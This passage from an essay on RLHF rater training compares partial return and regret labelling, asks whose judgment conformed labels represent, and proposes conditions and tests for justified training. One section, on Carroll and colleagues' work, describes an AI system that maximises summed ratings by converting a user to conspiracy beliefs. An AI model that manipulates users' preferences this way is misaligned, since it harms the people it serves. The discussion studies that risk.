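Decision analysts have long had a more modest method, which keeps people's answers and adjusts the numbers drawn from them. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker applied it to measuring utility, or how much an outcome is worth to someone. Analysts usually measure utility with gambles. They may ask what sure amount is as good as a given gamble, or what chance of winning makes a gamble as good as a given sure amount. Both questions would lead to the same utilities if people weighed chances as the standard theory of rational choice assumes, but in practice the utilities differ.

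Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker corrected the answers with average estimates from prospect theory, which describes how people actually treat risks and losses. For example, suppose someone says that $40 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of $100. On the standard reading, $40 is worth half as much to her as $100. But a common estimate is that people treat a 50% chance of a gain as if it were about 42%, so $40 would be worth about 42% as much to her as $100, which is almost in proportion to the money. In their experiment, these corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

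A designer could treat labels similarly. If separate tests showed that people give objects on the screen too much weight, she could reduce the inferred value of a coin to correct for this. The raters would not have to unlearn anything, and their original answers would be kept.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate, though, and an average can be wrong for any particular person. Someone also has to decide what counts as a distortion. Allais thought a careful person could reasonably give special weight to certainty, and an analyst who subtracts that weight replaces the person's judgment with her own. Bleichrodt and his colleagues recommended their correction for cases where an analyst can't discuss the inconsistencies with the person, which suggests they saw it as second best.

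### How much a small mistake can cost

Every repaired learner will still be slightly wrong about people, and some small mistakes can have large effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study learners that infer rewards from actions. They show that if such a learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or about how actions lead to results, it may infer a reward function that has almost nothing to do with the true one. Small mistakes about how random people's choices are don't have this effect.

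For example, suppose the delivery game had a loading bay that charges a fee on entry and pays 1,000 points one move later. A person who values a point on the next move at 0.99 of a point now will be indifferent to the bay if the fee is 990. The learner's data include her indifference and the 1,000-point payment, but its model assumes a discount factor of 0.98, so it infers a fee of 980. An agent that uses this fee with the person's true discount factor will treat every visit as a gain of 10 points, or ten coins, although the person gains nothing. If the bay paid a million points and the fee rose in proportion, the imaginary gain would be 10,000 points.

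The mistake about discounting is 0.01 in both cases, but the damage grows with the sums that pass through the bay. The damage has no upper limit unless the designer can rule out very large sums in advance. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, provided the set still includes the true one.

That largely explains why Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic. Their example of a small error with disastrous results is contrived. The person behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, except that she greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions, which happens to include the only action in the data. Their reassuring result, that the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, assumes, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward rises does not become attractive again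 as the reward rises further. They also give a simple navigation task that violates this assumption.

In their experiments, the learner had to infer a single number. In one, this was the position of a landing pad towards which ten people steered a spacecraft. The players handled gravity badly and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers made its model more like these players. A designer who knows that only coins, moves and the goal matter is in a similar situation, but one who lets the learner assign any value to any step is closer to the situation that worries Skalse and Abate.

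The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A learner that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, such a mistake leads the learner towards the opposite of what the person wants.

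### Reading old labels again

Changing the learner's model still requires assumptions about people. A rigid model may be wrong, and a flexible one needs an outside assumption to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

The advantage is that the designer can change her assumptions later without collecting new labels. Suppose 88% of untrained raters choose B. She first assumes partial return and infers that a coin's value, $c$, is −1. Later she assumes regret instead and reinterprets the same labels. If she holds the values of a move and the goal fixed, the difference between the clips is now $2c - 4$, because A is four moves further from the goal. Setting this equal to −2 gives $c = 1$, the correct value.

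Labels from trained raters are less useful to a designer who later changes the model, because no model can restore what those raters had learned to ignore. Even labels from untrained raters are useful later only if the designer has kept the clips and the exact question the raters were asked, and they can't reveal a value that none of the clips tested.

### The case for an easier rule

Despite this advantage, a designer might want raters to follow a rule that isn't natural to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite simpler algorithms, fewer labels and theoretical guarantees as reasons.

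Partial return is simpler to use than regret. The learner only has to add up the rewards in each clip, whereas regret requires it to compute the best way to play under every candidate reward function, which Knox and colleagues could do only approximately. Hejna and colleagues (2023) avoided this computation by learning behaviour directly from regret-based labels, but that leaves a designer who wants to know what people value with no reward function to inspect. Partial return also requires no assumptions about what raters think will happen after the clip, and Skalse and Abate's results show how dangerous such assumptions can be.

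The other two arguments favour regret. Knox and colleagues simulated raters who followed each rule perfectly on 100 versions of the delivery game. The learner reached near-optimal play more often with regret labels at every dataset size they tried. They also proved that unlimited regret labels are always enough to identify the best behaviour, whereas unlimited partial return labels sometimes aren't.

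These are good reasons to prefer labels that follow regret, if people can supply them. They are weaker reasons to train people for partial return, because that training moved raters further from their own way of answering and led to worse recovery. Neither the simulations nor the proof applies to raters who follow the rule with someone else's values, such as the numbers on a score sheet. A learner can recover those numbers efficiently and with a guarantee without learning what the raters themselves value.

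### Asking about outcomes and decisions separately

A designer may not have to choose one rule, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets that follow different rules. A lottery illustrates what this could add. Suppose a ticket wins 9 points half the time and loses 10 points the other half, while not buying it leaves the score unchanged. The ticket loses half a point on average, so buying it is a poor decision.

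Raters who judge only what happened in a clip will prefer winning to staying out, and staying out to losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 11 points, even though buying would then be a good decision. Their labels therefore don't show whether the prize justifies the risk. In principle, the learner could estimate the size of the prize from how often raters make mistakes, but no realistic dataset would reveal the difference between 9 points and 11. Under the logistic rule, raters would wrongly prefer staying out to winning about once in 8,000 comparisons for a prize of 9, and once in 60,000 for a prize of 11.

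Raters who judge the decision will prefer staying out when the prize is 9 and buying when it is 11. But they will rate a winning ticket and a losing one equally, because the decision to buy was the same. When the prize is 9, their labels show that the ticket was a bad buy but not which result anyone hoped for. From both datasets, the learner can infer that winning is better than losing and that a prize of 9 is too small.

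If the designer also varies the prize, she can find the prize at which raters start to approve of the ticket. Raters who approve at 11 points but not at 9 must count the loss as equal to a prize of about 10. This is consistent with *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which found that, in choices between two options, preferences are easier to identify when the outcome is more uncertain, even if people don't choose perfectly.

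This plan needs some influence over raters, since the learner must know which rule each label follows. Asking one question about outcomes and another about decisions may be enough, and people can answer both by their own standards. The wording has to elicit the intended judgments, though, and on the map with random tunnels, a question meant to elicit judgments of outcomes made the labels fit regret better. The designer would also have to pay for two sets of labels. But a rater who has to ignore the rest of the journey in one session could show in the other that she cares about it.

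## Whose judgment do the labels represent?

When a developer wants raters to apply a written policy, the training is meant to replace the raters' judgment with the designer's. This becomes a fault when somebody uses the labels as evidence of what the raters think or what the public wants. Whether training corrupted a set of labels therefore depends on whose judgment they were supposed to represent.

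Developers often don't state whose judgment the labels represent. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

### Three roles for a rater

In extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. The raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Coyne's clearest example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote in it that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off.

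In the evidence role, raters know or notice something that the designers don't, so a disagreement gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this role. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter raters by agreement.

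If raters have authority, designers have a reason to follow their judgments even when the designers think they are wrong. A lone crowdworker doesn't have this authority. Coyne suggests that a randomly chosen, representative group could have it, as a "mini-legislature", if the designers also consent to follow its decisions. One of his examples is jury learning, a 2022 method, but it fits awkwardly because the developer chooses which groups' judgments count and in what proportion.

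The table summarises how Coyne thinks each role should affect the choice of raters, the question and the checks. The last column applies his reasoning to training raters to fit a preference model.

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the answers | Training raters to conform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Proper |
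| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree with one another | Acceptable if raters still reach their own answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Use neither of these checks | Acceptable if it leaves the reported views alone |
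| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use neither of these checks | Undermines the role |

In extension, where raters apply the designer's judgment, a score sheet is an ordinary management tool. If the designer wants the system to treat a coin as worth 1 point, a rater who treats it as worth 3 has made a mistake. The designer learns nothing about the rater's values from the corrected label, but learning them wasn't her goal.

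Evidence about facts is easier to corrupt, because several opinions are better than one only if they can be wrong independently. Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of correctly judging which of two programs is safer. A majority of five raters will be right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 will be right 98% of the time. Now suppose the designer is also right 70% of the time and trains the raters until they always give her answer. The majority will then be right 70% of the time, however many raters she hires.

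A shared rule does the same damage wherever the rule fails. Raters trained to follow partial return, for example, will all tend to favour the car that is about to hit the wall. A thousand of them would be no better than one, but their agreement would look like a sign of quality. Training in a skill need not have this effect. If the designer taught raters how to test a program for faults, and each rater's accuracy rose to 80% with errors still unrelated, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time.

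When the evidence concerns a community's views, the designer can explain how to report a view but must not suggest which one. For example, a pollster can explain a seven-point scale without recommending a number.

Raters can be given the least training when their labels are supposed to carry authority. Coyne lists three practices that destroy the independence this authority depends on: selecting raters for agreement with the designers, calibrating them with worked examples, and overruling them when they deviate. Partial return training in the delivery game used worked examples and corrected practice answers. Those raters had no authority to begin with, but the same training would undermine the authority of a citizens' panel.

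### Their own values, the designer's rule

Coyne argues that extension and evidence usually can't be combined, because a rater can't both answer as the designer would and give an independent opinion. He allows an exception when the designer wants to follow the community's view of what is harmful. A rater who wants to carry out that wish should then report what the community thinks.

The invented punctual rater is a harder case once she has learned to add up what each move and coin is worth to her. Under Coyne's roles, a whole judgment belongs to one party, but here the designer decided that the values should be added and the rater decided what they were. That combination is coherent, and for clips that run to the goal it is the strongest argument for training raters.

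The designer told raters to leave delay out when labeling, so a rater's labels on short clips can't show that she minds it. Those labels accurately record what she thinks about coins, but a developer might mistakenly report from them that raters didn't mind delay.

The same division of labour is more troubling when raters have authority. Suppose a city asks a representative panel to choose between bus routes but tells members to consider only the first three stops. Every member votes by her own values, but the city has settled the most important issue, whether it matters where the bus ends up, so it can't honestly say that the panel chose the route.

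Training raters to conform can also carry out a representative group's choices. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and an AI system applies them to examples. The system's judgments then extend the group's views instead of the designers'. Human raters could do the same work, and it would be proper to train them to apply the group's principles strictly. By the same reasoning, a representative group could authorise designers to train raters to use partial return, if the group had heard what partial return leaves out and chose it anyway.

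### The public's name on the designer's answer

Coyne calls it misattribution when what developers say about their raters' role doesn't match how they use them. For example, a company might select raters who agree with its staff, then announce that its system reflects what people want.

Coyne considers this especially serious because it affects who takes the blame. A company that relied on independent experts can say it had good reason to trust them, and one that deferred to a representative panel can say the decision wasn't its to overrule. If the company determined the answers itself, neither excuse is valid, but the public may still accept one. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. He describes it as a risk and doesn't document a company doing it on purpose. The InstructGPT researchers stated openly whose preferences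 they were using.

Training raters to conform makes it easy to mistake their labels for their own preferences. Suppose 100 people follow a designer's score sheet, and 88 of them pick the clip with more coins. A company could report that 88% of people preferred that clip, but "preferred" would be wrong because the score sheet had told them how much to value a coin.

Labels from untrained raters can also be hard to attribute. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT instructions asked raters to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One rater may guess what the company wants, another may give her own opinion, and a third may imagine what most people would say. He calls the result fragmentation and suggests it partly explains why raters in RLHF so often disagree. Clear instructions would fix this, which is a good argument for telling raters whose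 standard to apply, but no reason to prefer the designer's standard to the rater's.

### What the question asks for

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) sets out a similar choice for people who build datasets. Descriptive labelling encourages raters to give their own views, while prescriptive labelling asks them to apply one view given in the guidelines. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind better, but they warn that if a dataset's creators don't choose between them, the labels will neither record the range of opinion nor reflect one opinion consistently.

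Even when raters work from the same rule, the wording of the task can change what their labels mean. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or short texts for each code, and 20 online workers labelled every item in each of two ways.

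One group never saw the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said yes to any of them. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their verdict. The code consisted only of those features, so one would expect the two methods to give the same result.

The share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 points for meals and dogs. Closing a 20-point gap would require four of the 20 labellers to change their answers. In most cases, the factual questions produced more violations. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of the individual comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

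Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. People who judge a violation know what the judgment is for, so the researchers told another group why they were asking the factual questions, for example to learn whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space. The gap remained. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after answering the factual questions, or whether they were asked about breaking the code or complying with it. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

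Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the factual answers, since one mistaken yes out of three was enough for a violation. People also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when judging violations, but they were picking features to justify a verdict, and anyone who found no violation had little reason to pick any.

Whatever the cause, the difference carried over to AI systems. Systems trained on the factual labels found more violations than people who had judged violations directly. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels.

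Partial return training also replaces an overall judgment with a calculation from parts, which can go wrong outside a game with known points. A rater comparing two pieces of code might count more faults in one and still judge it better. If a designer has her count faults and assumes that fewer is better, the label represents the rater's count and the designer's judgment.

The result also complicates Coyne's main recommendation, which is to split labelling into separate tasks, such as judging tone, factual accuracy and offensiveness, and to choose the raters' role in each. For instance, he would give designers the final say on tone but have representative raters decide whether a system should take sides in a political controversy. This makes it much clearer whose judgment each label represents. But someone then has to combine the separate labels, and the combination may not match people's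 judgments of whole replies.

### Tasters who never say what they like

Food companies have dealt with a similar problem by asking different people different questions. A trained panel describes the product, but "we do not ask them whether they like the product" (Lawless, 2013, *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*). Companies ask consumers who use the product that question instead, and are equally wary of asking consumers for technical descriptions.

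A describing panel usually has 8 to 12 members, whom the company screens for a normal sense of taste and smell. They try many products of one kind and agree on words for what they notice, dropping any word that expresses liking or disliking. Reference samples fix the scale. On one common scale, for example, a 2% sugar solution has an intensity of 2. Trainers check that panellists can repeat their own scores and agree with one another, and may give more training to those who score too high or too low. A liking test typically uses at least 100 untrained consumers per product, who rate it from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely".

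Ares and Varela's *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* gives two reasons for keeping trained panellists out of liking tests. Trained tasters have learned to set aside their preferences and apply specific criteria, and a panel of about ten people can't represent a market. Both reasons would hold even if training hadn't changed what the tasters enjoy. A panellist may still like the same yoghurt she liked before the course, but her scores no longer show which one she likes.

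The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also keeps the two kinds of test separate. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2017) is mainly about objective description, and it defines a liking test as a measure of what a specified population of consumers prefers. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2014), a separate standard for liking tests, gives instructions for specifying the target population and recruiting a sample before it describes test methods.

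The half of the old rule that reserves description for trained tasters is now in dispute. Ares and Varela report that untrained consumers can describe products reliably, at least on average and with suitable methods. They also argue that trained tasters do not work like instruments, because their answers still depend on context. But they find wide agreement that trained tasters should not do liking tests. A company can therefore ask untrained people to describe products or to say how much they like them, but training people to describe products rules them out for liking tests.

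An AI developer could divide the work in the same way. Trained raters would record what happens in each clip, such as the number of moves, the coins collected and the distance left to the goal. Untrained people would say which clip they preferred, and the learner would estimate how much each recorded feature mattered to them. The training would make the descriptions more accurate, while the values would still come from the untrained people. Dividing the work is harder when it takes expertise to understand what is being judged. Anyone can tell whether they like a yoghurt, but many people would need to learn what a program does before they could say whether they wanted it.

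### Who is missing from the dataset

Like a good survey, a liking test starts from a population. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers collect and combine people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a system may say. They find that it falls short of established standards for survey research. The weaknesses they identify include how developers define the population, whether the questions measure what they should, and how developers combine and interpret the answers.

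Removing a rater who keeps disagreeing with the designers is quality control if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment. But if raters are a sample of a community and their labels are evidence of what it wants, removing her leaves a gap in the sample, and majority voting can widen that gap.

Suppose half of a system's future users are punctual and half are collectors. A screening test passes 90% of the collectors but only 40% of the punctual people, because its designer takes their lack of interest in coins for confusion. The punctual share of the raters falls to

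$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.31$$

Suppose five randomly chosen raters judge each pair of clips, each votes with her own group, and the majority decides. Where the two groups disagree, the majority chooses the punctual view 17% of the time. Without the screening test, it would have done so half the time.

Replacing the excluded raters with people of the same age, sex and nationality would not necessarily help. The sample would match the population on every characteristic the developer recorded, but if punctual people are spread evenly across those groups, they would still be missing. Coyne describes a pool as representative when it roughly matches the population's demographic diversity. That is a reasonable starting point for recruitment, but it can't show whether the selection process removed people with particular opinions.

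Real filters can be just as severe or as biased. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed more than half of the people in their rewording experiment. Ghafouri and colleagues considered dropping the less consistent raters, who were also more lenient about harm.

Coyne distinguishes diversity (including a wide range of people) from representation (including them in the right proportions). When raters supply evidence about harm, diversity may matter more, because people in a particular situation may be the only ones who can foresee how a system would hurt them. A designer who removes them for disagreeing with the majority loses that information. When raters act as an authority, the group's standing comes from being representative, so excluding people for their views damages its claim to decide.

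### An honest description of conformed labels

Outsiders usually can't check any of this. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, and concluded that current disclosure isn't enough to judge how well deployed systems reflect a range of values. Because they studied what OpenAI published, their work can't establish how its raters worked in practice.

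Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who produces a dataset disclose the exact questions raters saw and state which uses the labels suit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which considers how to make the method more pluralistic, treats selecting raters, guiding them and combining their answers as separate issues. An honest description of labels from trained raters would also cover all three, because at each stage a designer can influence whose judgment the labels represent.

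On selection, it would identify the population that the raters represent, if any, and give the number of people the developer removed and the answers that led to their removal. On guidance, it would include the training text and practice questions, and show whose answers counted as correct. It would also identify who decided what a coin or a delay was worth, and what raters had to ignore. On combination, it would show whether a majority vote or an average hid disagreement.

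Some of these details vary from label to label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can later trace a label to its instruction. It proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label. For trained raters, a similar record could show which labels they based on the designer's rule and which they based on their own judgment because the rule gave no answer.

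An honest description of the partial return labels in the delivery game would be that ten people recruited online compared short clips after the researchers had taught them how the game is scored and trained them to choose the clip with the higher total so far, ignoring what might happen next. The labels show how well these people could apply that rule to the game's points, not what anybody wants from a delivery vehicle. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published the details needed to write such a description, but someone who received only the labels could easily take them for the ten people's own preferences.

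## When is changing the raters justified, and how could one check?

Before collecting any labels, a designer has to decide whether to change how her raters answer or change the model that interprets their answers. Describing the labels honestly afterwards won't repair a bad choice. Public policy researchers have argued about a similar decision, because governments can either work around people's habits of choosing or try to improve them.

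### Steering people and teaching them

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes two ways of influencing decisions without laws or payments. A nudge steers people towards one option but leaves them free to take another. For example, an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is relying on their inertia. A boost teaches people a skill they can use for their own purposes, such as restating "a 1% chance" as "2 people in 200", which makes medical statistics easier to reason about. A boost works only if people cooperate, so whoever offers it has to be open about its aim, and people can decline. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff infer that someone who takes up a boost wants what it offers, whereas a successful nudge may not reflect what anyone wants.

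By this distinction, telling raters how the learner will interpret their labels is a boost, while rewording a question so that they start judging by partial return without noticing is a nudge. Training in partial return has features of both. Like a boost, it is open, takes effort and teaches raters a new calculation. But the calculation serves the designer's purposes, and it helps raters express themselves only if it includes what they care about.

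Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, doubts that such categories can settle whether an influence is acceptable. For example, some advocates of boosting recommend longer family meals, which seem to lead children to eat more fruit and vegetables. Bovens points out that only the person who plans the meal gains a skill, which they use to nudge the children. Rater training can work the same way if the designer becomes better at interpreting labels while the training merely steers the raters.

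In another of Bovens's examples, better understanding may lead to worse results. For every 200 women who go for breast screening, one avoids dying of breast cancer and three have treatment they didn't need. A very clear chart of these numbers might lead more women to decline screening, and some of them would die. Bovens suggests that health officials might accept slightly poorer understanding to save lives. A designer may be tempted to accept it too, because raters who fully understand what partial return leaves out may refuse to follow it, which would lower fit. But lower fit doesn't cause deaths, and if she wants to know what raters value, their refusal is useful evidence.

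### Why no standard is free of value judgments

With a formal test of legitimate influence, the designer would not have to make these judgments. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) looked for a standard for AI systems that can change what their users want. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, $\theta$, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The AI's actions can change $\theta$.

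They give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. After three exposures his ratings add up to 100, so a system that maximises their total will convert him. A system that always used his initial ratings would not show him the theories. But if Bob had been a believer at the start, that system would try to keep him a believer, even after he had changed his mind.

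Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's reward functions should count. Each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing. One of the cautious ones, based on a requirement they call unambiguous desirability, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

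Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, as judged by someone in state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The condition therefore requires every possible version of the person to consider the system at least as good as no system. In Bob's case, only the policy of doing nothing meets this condition.

Even this test requires someone to decide what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. Someone who hates her first piano lesson and loves every later one has the same pattern of ratings as Bob, but few people would object to a teacher who got her through the first lesson.

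Later work has the same difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating how AI systems influence human preferences over time. The central question then becomes which influence is acceptable, but somebody still has to answer it.

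If raters value a coin at 0 before training and at 1 afterwards, mathematics alone can't show which number to believe, so any conditions for justified training rest on a value judgment. The five proposed here assume that a rater's own considered view matters more than consistent labels or the designer's convenience. They apply when the labels are meant as evidence of what raters value. A designer who only wants people to apply her written policy needs to meet only the last, which is to describe the labels truthfully.

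### Five conditions for training raters

Training should correct misunderstandings about the task, such as how the learner interprets labels, without telling raters what to value. To check this, one can ask whether the trainer could have written the lesson without knowing what the rater values. "The program receives only the clip" passes this check, but "coins are worth a detour" does not. But a trainer can also steer raters with true statements, which checking the lesson sentence by sentence would not reveal. For example, if the lesson mentions the cost of fuel before every pair and never mentions what the coins could buy, raters will probably start to penalise moves more heavily.

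That is one reason to also require that raters endorse the rule once they know what the learner will infer from their answers and what the rule leaves out. But training can produce the endorsement, just as Bob approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them. Asking only before training isn't enough either, because people may not understand a rule until they have tried it. The designer should ask both before and after, and take a refusal at either point as a reason to look more closely. She must also count the people who refuse, because dropping them would make the endorsement look unanimous even if she has persuaded no one.

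People can endorse a rule and discover only later that it gives them no way to express something important. A reasonable requirement is that the dataset as a whole lets raters express the concerns that bear on the task. Fifty comparisons of short clips can't express everything that matters to a person, with or without training. But if one question tells raters to ignore what happens after the clip, another should let them judge whole trips. The designer could also add a button that means "the rule makes me choose the path I like less". If a rater pressed it on 20 of her 50 pairs, the designer would know that the rule was leaving out a lot, and which pairs to ask about again.

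The effect on raters' values should not outlast the task, because people who sign up for an hour of labelling haven't agreed to have their values changed. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose a test that seems to point the other way. An intervention was probably a nudge if behaviour reverts once it ends, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour persists. They cite a computer course in handling probabilities whose students had lost none of their skill 15 weeks later. By this test, training that raters forget immediately is more suspect than training that lasts.

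The two tests are compatible if the condition applies to values but not to knowledge. A rater can keep what she learned, such as that a shorter road exists or how a learner interprets labels. But an hour of adding up coins should not leave her with a fondness for them. It may be hard to tell that fondness from a sincere change of mind, though. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on moral preferences that shift over time, argues that developers need to understand why people's answers changed before deciding which answers to use.

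Finally, the developer should describe the labels truthfully. Even a scheme with bad training can meet this condition, since a developer could publish the whole score sheet and still have learned nothing about what the raters value. The description mainly protects people who use the labels later, and only if they receive it with the labels.

### Four ways of changing raters

The least troubling way to change raters is to tell them what happens after a clip ends. Suppose a clip stops while a car is heading for a wall, and some raters assume that the trip is over. Telling them that the car will keep going gives them a fact and lets them decide how bad a crash would be. If the explanation is true of the agent on the screen, raters seem to have little reason to object.

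However, the learner's model should also change to one that takes the future into account, such as regret or bootstrapped return. In the coin example, raters who learn that the vehicle still has to reach its goal will choose clip B, which ends nearer the goal, more often. If the share choosing B rises from 88% to 95%, a learner that assumes partial return will lower its estimate of a coin's value from −1 to about −1.5. The explanation makes the labels better evidence of what raters want, but it also makes this learner's error worse.

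Rewording the question is acceptable if the new question openly asks what the designer wants to know. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered three questions for partial return. They rejected "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", although raters would have known exactly what to suppose and could have answered by their own values. With the question they chose, about "immediate outcomes", raters have to guess how far "immediate" extends. For regret, they considered asking which path an expert would be more likely to take. That would have failed the first condition, because raters would be predicting someone else's judgment.

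A new question probably has little lasting effect on anyone's values, and the designer can make it less like a nudge by telling raters why she chose it. The greater risk is that it won't work as she expects, as happened on the map with random tunnels. She should first try the question in a game where she knows the points and see which model fits the answers. If an available model fits the answers to a neutral question reasonably well, as the regret model did in the delivery game, she should keep that question and change the learner.

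Training in regret does well on endorsement, since the trainees mostly agreed with the rule. It also leaves more room for what raters care about, because raters consider the rest of the journey. But outside a game with known points, marking routes as right or wrong gives raters a verdict. The calculations also seem to tire people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching raters to judge regret by intuition instead, which might help.

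If people's untrained answers already lean toward the regret model, the designer has less reason to train them in it. She could get much of the benefit by switching the learner to a regret model, then limit the training to facts that raters overlook, such as a shorter road. If raters can't tell which route is best, the learner should use a model based on what the raters expect to happen.

The hardest case to justify is training people in partial return when they only half agree with it. The trainees' survey answers about the rule had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the seven-point scale, so most of the ten were probably near the middle rather than split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. The same trainees rated the explanations of the rule 5.8 out of 7 for helpfulness, so people can evidently find a lesson helpful without accepting its conclusion.

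A defender could reply that the survey used the wrong question, because a rater might deny that a higher score so far makes a path better, yet accept the rule as a convention for communicating with the program, much as people fill in a form without believing its categories are right. A designer should ask raters directly whether they accept the convention. But even raters who accepted it could not use short clips to show that they care where the vehicle is heading, so the learner's model should change. Training raters to judge by partial return is easier to defend when the clips run to the end of the task, raters use their own valuations, and they have agreed to the convention after learning what it leaves out.

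### Why steady answers prove little

A designer who decides to train her raters can first test the training on a small group. The most obvious test is to repeat some pairs, reword the question or swap the order of the clips, and see whether the answers stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such checks but point out that the checks miss a rater who consistently judges the wrong thing. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answers a month later.

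Repeating or rewording a pair doesn't detect a rater who has learned to conform well. It changes how the question is asked, so a steady answer shows only that the way of asking made no difference. A rater who follows a score sheet will probably answer more consistently than one who weighs coins against delay. Training could therefore improve every measure of consistency while removing the evidence of what raters want.

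Practice scores from the partial return training don't solve the problem, because every trainee followed the rule on the same share of the last six practice pairs, so the scores could not distinguish trainees. To find out whether raters' values affect their labels, researchers have to vary the values or look for them somewhere else. The table compares repeated pairs with four tests that do one or the other.

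| Test | Loss | Substitution | Value change | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or reword pairs | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Give raters private goals | Detects, for concerns the goals include | Detects | Misses | Detects, if the designer counts removals for each goal |
| Train groups in different rules | Detects, if the rules lose different things | Detects, if it differs between groups | Misses, if both groups change alike | Misses, if both groups face the same screening |
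| Compare choices before and after a delay | Misses | Misses | Detects, but may confuse it with habit | Misses |
| Ask raters to judge the result | Detects, if it affects behaviour | Detects, if it affects behaviour | Misses, if only trained raters judge | Detects, if removed raters judge too |

### Giving raters private goals

In the first test, each rater receives a card that states how much moves, coins and an early arrival are worth to her. She earns a bonus if an agent trained on labels from people with her card scores well under the values on that card. The trainers don't see the cards. They teach everyone the same rule, using examples with different point values, and the learner then estimates a reward function for each kind of card.

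Suppose that a move subtracts 1 point on every card, but a coin is worth 3 on half of the cards and −1 on the other half. In the trainers' examples, a coin is worth 1. If $b$ is how far raters rely on their cards instead of the trainers' points, the learner will recover a coin value of roughly

$$\hat{c} = b\,c + (1-b)\,c_T$$

where $c$ is the value on the card and $c_T$ is the value in the training.

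| How raters value coins | Recovered value, cards with 3 | Recovered value, cards with −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the card alone ($b=1$) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Halfway between ($b=0.5$) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| By the trainers' points alone ($b=0$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

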